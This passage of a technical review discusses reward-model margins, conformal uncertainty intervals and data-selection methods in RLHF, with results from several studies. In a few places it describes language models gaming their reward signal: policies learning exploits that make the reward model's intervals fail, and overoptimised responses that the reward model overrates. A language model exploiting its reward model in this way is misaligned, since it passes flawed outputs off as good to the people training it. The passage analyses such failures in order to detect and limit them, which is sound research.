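The paper's example has four responses with an average score of 9. A helpful answer scores 8 and gets an advantage of −0.15, while a padded answer scores 20 and gets 1.66. If the padded answer has a noise variance of 100 and the others have 1, its advantage falls to about 0.40, but the helpful answer's also falls, to −0.22, because the padded answer still raises the group average. The paper's conversion from interval width to noise variance also overestimates the noise. It divides the full width of a 90% interval by 1.645, which for a normal distribution gives twice the standard deviation and four times the variance.

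In the experiments, UARM selected the half of the test responses with the narrowest intervals and predicted their ratings. The table shows R², the share of the ratings' variance that the predictions explain.

| Dataset | Random half, ordinary model | Best other method | UARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.357 | 0.527 | 0.543 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.563 | 0.770 | 0.794 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.850 | 0.955 | 0.985 |

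The improvement over the best alternative is small but consistent. These results show that narrow intervals help identify accurate scores on familiar data. The comparison omits how often the intervals contain the true rating. Pan and colleagues say in the abstract that UARM reduces reward hacking, but they train no language model against it in the reported experiments and leave broader tests of that kind to future work.

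### Do the guarantees survive a change in the policy?

The main objection to using conformal methods in RLHF is that training changes the model's responses, so calibration examples from the starting model are no longer exchangeable with the trained model's responses. If 15% of the trained model's responses are of a new kind on which the intervals always fail, and coverage on the rest stays at 90%, overall coverage falls to 76.5%. Responses that exploit the reward model are likely to be of this kind.

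A mild change between the calibration and test data may do little harm. Jung and colleagues calibrated their judges on responses from one group of language models and tested them on responses from another. The judges still met an 85% target in 91% of runs, although the share of pairs they answered fell from 63.2% to 55.4%.

Badshah and colleagues found that a change in difficulty broke the guarantee. They set thresholds on RewardBench, which is relatively easy for the judges, and used them on MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena. Error rates rose to 15% to 20%, above the 10% limit. Qwen2.5-32B, for example, answered 98% of the MT-Bench pairs and was wrong on 19% of them. Thresholds set on MT-Bench kept errors on RewardBench at 3.5% to 5.3%, but the judges answered far fewer pairs than the limit allowed.

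Weighted conformal prediction, which Tibshirani and colleagues introduced in 2019, can correct for a known change in the data. It weights each calibration example by its probability under the new distribution divided by its probability under the old one. This suits RLHF in principle, because a developer can compute how likely each language model is to write a given response, and people's opinion of a response doesn't depend on which model wrote it.

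The difficulty is that the weights quickly become very uneven. Under the standard RLHF solution, they are proportional to e^(score/β), where β sets the drift penalty. If the starting model's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, then 1,000 calibration examples are worth roughly the following:

| β | Drift from the starting model (KL divergence) | Equivalent number of equally weighted examples |
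|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 370 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 18 |
| 0.25 | 8 | A handful at most |

For a 90% target, the method also returns the whole scale as its interval whenever the new response's weight exceeds 10% of the total. This happens with responses that the trained model favours far more than the starting model did, which are usually the highest-scoring ones. The guarantee still holds, but the intervals give no information about the responses most likely to be overrated.

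Adaptive conformal inference, introduced by Gibbs and Candès in 2021, adjusts the intervals as new labels arrive. After each label, it updates the working miss rate a by

new a = a + γ × (target miss rate − miss)

where "miss" is 1 if the interval missed the true rating and 0 if it did not, and γ is the step size. With a target of 10% and γ = 0.01, each miss lowers a by 0.009, which widens the next interval, and each success raises it by 0.001. Over a long run, the share of misses approaches 10% even if the data keep changing.

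This requires a steady supply of human ratings during training, and it reacts only after errors occur. If the language model learns an exploit that makes half the intervals miss, *a* falls by an average of 0.004 per label. It therefore takes about 25 labels to fall from 10% to zero, at which point the interval covers the whole scale. Training may reinforce the exploit many times before then. Because the guarantee applies to the long-run average, coverage can also be poor in one period if it is higher in another.

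Pan and colleagues compare both methods with UARM, but on fixed datasets with no change in policy, so their results don't show how well either method would work while a policy is being trained. On HelpSteer, the weighted method had an R² of 0.438 and the adaptive one 0.476, both lower than UARM's. UARM is calibrated once, before policy training, on data like its training set, and they acknowledge that a severe change during optimisation may make it less reliable.

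A developer can also pause training, collect human ratings of the current model's responses, and calibrate again. This restores the guarantee, but only for that version of the model. In best-of-N sampling, the language model stays fixed, so a developer can calibrate on the winning responses to a random sample of prompts. The winners for new prompts are exchangeable with the calibration examples as long as the prompts come from the same source and N stays the same.

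## Can margins decide which comparisons to keep, relabel or send to a stronger judge?

Margins can be useful for sorting comparisons even when they are on the wrong scale. Developers use them to find wrong labels, select training pairs, choose which pairs people should label next, and decide when a fast reward model should pass a pair to a slower but stronger judge. Studies give conflicting advice about small margins, partly because they measure "small" differently.

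When a pair already has a label, the signed margin is the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. A signed margin of −5 means that the reward model strongly disagrees with the label. The absolute margin does not depend on the label, so it is 5 for the same pair and is small only when the two scores are close. A rule that selects the "smallest" margins may therefore select strong disagreements or pairs with close scores, depending on whether it uses signed or absolute margins.

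### Finding wrong labels

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) ran an early test in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, using models that are now several generations old. They trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, shuffling the training pairs each time, and averaged the ten signed margins for each pair. The average was negative for about a quarter of the training pairs, even though every model had trained on their labels. The team then sorted a separate validation set by average margin and had GPT-4 relabel it.

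| Validation pairs | GPT-4 agreed with the original label |
|---|---|
| The 500 with the lowest signed margins | 16.4% |
| Those with margins near zero | 54.4% |
| The 500 with the highest signed margins | 95.6% |

GPT-4 makes errors too, and may share some with the reward models, but the trend is strong.

The team also sorted the training data by margin and trained a new reward model on each tenth. The two tenths with the lowest margins produced models that did worse than guessing on the validation set, and the next two produced models that were correct about half the time. The other six produced good models, though the tenth with the highest margins did not produce the best one. Reversing the labels in the lowest two tenths turned those pairs into useful training data.

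This method relies on most labels being right, so that the wrong ones contradict what the models have learned. If most annotators prefer fluent wrong answers, the correct labels get negative margins, and cleaning removes them.

A later benchmark, *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025), favours removing suspect pairs over reversing them. It compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data by training Llama-3-8B on each cleaned dataset with direct preference optimisation (DPO), then scoring its responses with a reward model not used in the cleaning. One method averages the signed margins of eight reward models trained on the dataset itself and treats the pairs with the lowest 10% to 40% of averages as errors. Another uses six public reward models and flags a pair if more than half of them score the rejected response higher, so it uses only the signs of the margins.

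| Cleaning method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Lowest margins, removed | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Lowest margins, reversed | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| Majority of six models, removed | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority of six models, reversed | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |

Removing flagged pairs worked better than reversing their labels in seven of the eight comparisons. Yeh and Li examined 50 flagged pairs from HelpSteer2 and found that many had vague or incomplete prompts, which a different label cannot fix.

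The benefit of removing the comparisons with the lowest margins is uncertain. The table gives the best of four cut-offs for each dataset, which favours the method, and the results did not change smoothly with the cut-off. On HelpSteer2, removing the lowest 10% reduced the average reward from 6.51 to 5.66, but removing the lowest 20% gave 6.53. The benchmark also has no answer key, so it cannot show how many of the removed labels were wrong.

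Cleaning data by margin can also damage calibration. In the earlier example of 100 pairs that a reward model cannot tell apart, the calibrated margin was 0.85, so the 30 pairs with minority labels have signed margins of −0.85. If a developer removes or reverses those 30 labels, which may reflect real disagreement, all the labels in the dataset will agree and the next reward model's margins can grow without limit. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) replaces the hard cut-off with an estimated probability that each label is reversed, based on features such as the margin and the responses' lengths. This method still requires a way to distinguish mistakes from minority opinions.

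### Training on large margins or small ones

Some developers leave the labels unchanged but train on only part of the data. The argument for keeping pairs with small margins is based on the slope of the Bradley-Terry loss, which determines how strongly a pair changes the model. The size of the slope is 1 − σ(m), where m is the signed margin, so it is 0.12 at a margin of 2, 0.5 at 0 and 0.88 at −2.

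*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025) bases a selection method on this argument. Instead of a reward model, Qi, Xu and Jin used DPO's implicit reward, which measures how much more likely a response became during preference training. They kept the 10% of pairs with the lowest signed margins and trained small reward models on them. On RewardBench, these models beat models trained on a random 10% by 1.3 to 4.0 points across four datasets. They beat models trained on the full data for only one of the four. With the Skywork data, the model trained on the selected pairs had 61% accuracy on reasoning, compared with 84% for the model trained on the full dataset.

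The argument depends on the labels being correct. Qi and colleagues treat the slope as largest at zero because negative margins should not occur in good data, but their method selects the most negative margins first. If a quarter of the margins are negative, as in the HH-RLHF test, the lowest tenth are all negative.

Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, reached the opposite conclusion. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by DPO on 2,000 pairs chosen in various ways, using both the implicit margin and the external margin from a Skywork reward model. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's responses to reference responses.

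| Pairs used for training | TL;DR summaries | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| Highest external margins | 66.3% | 82.3% | 91.2% |
| External margins near zero | 42.0% | 76.5% | 73.3% |
| Lowest external margins | 22.0% | 69.8% | 25.8% |
| Highest implicit margins | 30.8% | 92.3% | 89.8% |
| Implicit margins near zero | 43.0% | 81.3% | 77.1% |
| Lowest implicit margins | 19.8% | 32.0% | 37.0% |
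| Highest combined margins | 83.3% | 90.3% | 91.7% |
| All pairs | 36.8% | 92.0% | 81.0% |

Margins near zero did worse than random selection in all six tests, and the lowest margins did worse still. High margins from a single source were not reliably better than random either. The external and implicit margins were only weakly correlated, so Deng and colleagues combined them. They rescaled each margin to a number between 0 and 1 and treated the two numbers, p and q, as independent probabilities that the label is right:

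combined probability = pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q))

Values of 0.8 and 0.7 give 0.90, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.5, so a pair ranks highly only if neither source strongly contradicts the label. The developer chooses the limits used in the rescaling, so the result can rank pairs but is not a calibrated probability.

The two studies' results conflict even on the same dataset, UltraFeedback. In Deng and colleagues' study, training on the pairs with the lowest implicit margins did far worse than training on random pairs (37.0% versus 82.9%). In Qi and colleagues' study, a language model trained by DPO on the lowest-margin pairs did slightly better than one trained on random pairs (18.4% versus 17.5%, both against stronger opponents than Deng and colleagues used). The studies used different models to compute the margins, trained different language models and kept different numbers of pairs. Neither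 study shows which of these differences explains the conflicting results.

A pair with a small margin may be difficult but correctly labelled, a tie, or mislabelled. The first kind teaches the model a distinction it has missed, but a tie adds noise because its label is arbitrary, and a wrong label moves the model in the wrong direction. Near a margin of zero, right and wrong labels change the model by about the same amount, so each wrong label roughly cancels a right one. If GPT-4 was correct about the near-zero pairs in HH-RLHF, about 46 of every 100 labels were wrong, which left the equivalent of eight correctly labelled pairs. If only five had been wrong, 90 would have remained. Selecting small-margin pairs for training therefore makes more sense with clean datasets than with noisy ones.

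Pairs with small margins can still carry information. In Wu's experiments with corrupted labels, swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins flipped 40% of the smaller model's preferences, while swapping them on the 30% with the largest margins flipped 23%. If the original labels on the small-margin pairs had been random, swapping them would have made no difference.

Large and small margins can both be useful when they come from different models. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, look for pairs on which a reward model has a clear preference that the language model has not yet learned:

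alignment potential = |reward model's margin| − |implicit margin|

Using absolute values keeps some mislabelled pairs from ranking highly. In one example, the reward model favoured a wrong answer by 6.2, while the language model favoured the correct one by 5.5. Subtracting the signed margins would give 11.7, making the pair look very valuable. The formula above gives 0.7, below the dataset's average of about 1.3. On the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, two language models scored 2.5 and 6.2 points higher when trained on the top-ranked 40% of pairs than on a random 40%. But the developer has to tune the scale of the implicit margin, and changing it changes which pairs rank highest.

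The pair with the largest margin may not be the best one to train on. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) generated 200 responses per prompt and found that pairs with small margins trained language models poorly. However, pairing responses two standard deviations above and below the average score usually worked better than pairing the highest with the lowest, by about 3 points in one case. This fits the earlier finding that extreme scores tend to belong to overrated responses. In *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025), training on pairs with score gaps of at least 3 beat training on gaps of 1 or 2. The paper attributes this to fewer errors by the language model that scored the responses.

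### Choosing which pairs people should label

Before a pair has a label, only the absolute margin is available. Active learning commonly requests labels for the pairs with the smallest margins. Those labels are the hardest to predict, so they seem to offer the most information.

A small margin does not show whether the reward model has learned too little to judge a pair or people disagree about it. If people are evenly split, a developer would need about 385 votes on the pair to estimate the split to within 5 percentage points, and the best margin would still be zero. This may be why Gleave and Irving found that choosing pairs to label because their predicted preference was closest to 50% was no better than choosing at random. *Diverging Preferences* found that margins were smaller on ties but not on pairs that split annotators, so many of the wasted labels may go to ties rather than disputes.

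A cheap first label provides more to work with, because the developer can then use the signed margin. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, use it to combine AI and human labels:

1. A general language model labels all the pairs.
2. The developer trains a reward model on these labels and ranks the pairs by signed margin.
3. The developer reverses the labels with the most negative margins without asking anyone.
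4. People label pairs from the next part of the ranking, where the AI labels are also unreliable.
5. The developer trains a new reward model on the human labels and the AI labels with high margins, then repeats the process from step 2.

The method sets the cut-off for step 3 by finding the point near the top of the ranking where the margins start to rise sharply. If that point is at a margin of 3, the method reverses the labels of comparisons with margins below −3. On HH-RLHF and a summarisation dataset, *RLTHF* matched the quality of full human labelling with 6% to 7% of the human labels.

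The method is weakest when the language model and the reward model trained on its labels share an error. If the language model consistently favours polished wrong answers, pairs with such answers will have high margins, and nobody will recheck most of these pairs. People do check a sample of high-margin pairs, but the sample is less than 0.1% of the data and can reveal only widespread disagreement.

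Some methods use the reward model to expand its own training set. In *ChARM*, Fang and colleagues add the score margin to the likelihood-based margin they require in training. Pairs with a high total go into the training set, and those with a low total go to a stronger language model for rewriting. The rest wait for the next round. This reduces the need for expert labels, but a pair that the model confidently misjudges can enter the training data and reinforce the error.

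### Sending uncertain pairs to a stronger judge

*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, by Xu and colleagues, sends difficult pairs of responses to DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons at length before giving a verdict. The reward model is a pairwise version of Llama-3.1-8B, trained on 6,766 pairs from HelpSteer2-Preference. It reads both responses together and outputs one number for the pair, rather than separate scores whose overall level is arbitrary.

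The method, called SNGP (spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process), converts the model's final hidden state into 4,096 features, φ. Pairs with nearby hidden states get similar features. From these the model computes a logit, g, and an uncertainty, u:

g = φᵀβ

u = √(1 + λ φᵀSφ), where S = (τI + the sum of p(1 − p)φφᵀ over the training pairs)⁻¹

Here β is a list of learned weights, p is the predicted probability for each training pair, I is the identity matrix, and λ and τ are constants. The logit g measures how strongly the features favour one response. The uncertainty u is close to 1 when the training data contain many pairs with similar features, and rises as the new pair becomes less similar to them. The final margin is the logit divided by the uncertainty, g/u. For example, a logit of 3 implies 95% confidence, but dividing it by an uncertainty of 1.5 gives a margin of 2, which implies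 88%.

The uncertainty depends on the model's predicted probabilities as well as on distance. Because of the factor p(1 − p), a training pair that the model rates at 50% reduces the uncertainty about 25 times as much as a similar one rated at 99%. The uncertainty also depends on how well the hidden states represent differences between pairs. Spectral normalisation limits how much a layer can stretch distances, but Xu and colleagues apply it only near the end of the network, so earlier layers may still give very different pairs similar hidden states.

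If u exceeds a threshold, the pair goes to DeepSeek-R1. The table compares this rule with sending the same number of pairs at random.

| Benchmark | Share sent to the judge | Accuracy, most uncertain pairs | Accuracy, random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| | 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% |
| | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| | 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
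| | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| | 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| | 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

With fewer than half the calls, the rule achieved 86% of the judge's possible improvement on RewardBench and 69% on RM-Bench. The judge took longer on uncertain pairs, but choosing pairs by uncertainty still beat choosing them at random for the same running time. On RewardBench, sending the judge 24.1% of pairs, chosen by uncertainty, took 540 seconds and gave 90.6% accuracy, while sending 42.5% at random took 541 seconds and gave 89.1%.

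The study never routes pairs by margin, so these results do not show that the margin would do worse. Random selection is an easy baseline to beat. In the *WildReward* test on RM-Bench's medium-difficulty pairs, the reward models were right on 87% of the half with the larger margins and about 78% overall. DeepSeek-R1 was right on 91.3% of the medium-difficulty pairs. If it were equally accurate on both halves, sending it the half with the smaller margins would give an overall accuracy of about 89%, compared with 85% for sending it a random half. The real advantage could be smaller, because DeepSeek-R1 may also be less accurate on pairs with small margins.

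Xu and colleagues prefer routing by u because a small logit may reflect human disagreement, which a judge can't resolve. That is a good reason when human preferences are the standard, but it applies less to RM-Bench, where a small logit on a mathematics pair means the reward model failed to clearly separate the correct answer from the incorrect one. A direct test would compare routing by u, by absolute margin and by both, with the same number of judge calls.

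The uncertainty estimate may also work partly by identifying subjects unfamiliar to the reward model. On RM-Bench, sending 44.1% of the pairs to the judge raised accuracy from 59.5% to 83.5% in mathematics and from 54.2% to 78.3% in code, but only from 67.1% to 73.2% in chat and from 91.2% to 92.7% in safety. It would also be useful to compare uncertainty-based selection with a simple rule that sends mathematics and code pairs to the judge.

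The benefit for a trained language model is less clear. Xu and colleagues used the combined system in reinforcement learning, with four responses to each of 19,456 prompts. Each response's reward depended on its average margin over the other three, and a verdict from the judge, DeepSeek-R1, counted as a margin of 2, 0 or −2. When about 18% of pairs went to the judge, the trained model won 29.8% of comparisons on the Arena-Hard benchmark, against 28.5% with random routing and 28.1% with no judge. The margin of error was about 2 points, so these differences could be due to chance.

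*Reward Model Routing in Alignment* (2025) instead trains a separate router that takes the prompt and both responses and predicts which of several reward models is most likely to choose correctly. Such a router can learn from the reward models' actual errors, but finding those errors requires labelled pairs.

### Checks before relying on a margin

A developer should start by testing the margins on labelled pairs of responses from the current language model, sampled at random so that they include large margins as well as small ones. A good benchmark result is not enough to justify selecting pairs by margin. The external reward model used by Deng and colleagues was the best of its size on RewardBench, but training on its highest-margin pairs from HH-RLHF gave no better results than training on random pairs.

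The next step is to sort these pairs by absolute margin, divide them into bins and calculate the accuracy in each, much as Wang and colleagues did with groups of 500. Small bins give imprecise estimates. If the true accuracy is 80%, the observed accuracy has a standard error of nearly 6 points with 50 pairs and about 3 with 200. It is also important to calculate accuracy separately for each subject. The model that Xu and colleagues trained was right on 91.2% of safety pairs but only 54.2% of code pairs, so an overall figure would be wrong for both.

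If accuracy rises with the margin but does not match the implied probabilities, temperature scaling may correct the mismatch. The developer should hold out some labelled pairs to test the result. Even a few labels can help, as the 100 labelled programs did in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*. If accuracy does not rise with the margin, rescaling will not help.

These checks need repeating after each update to the language model, because its responses change. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, overoptimisation returned soon after each reward-model update. New labels are needed even when the reward is rising. Wu used a reward model trained with half its labels swapped to choose the highest-scoring of up to 64 responses per prompt. The highest score rose steadily with the number of responses, but a reward model trained on the original labels scored the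 chosen responses no higher than randomly picked ones.
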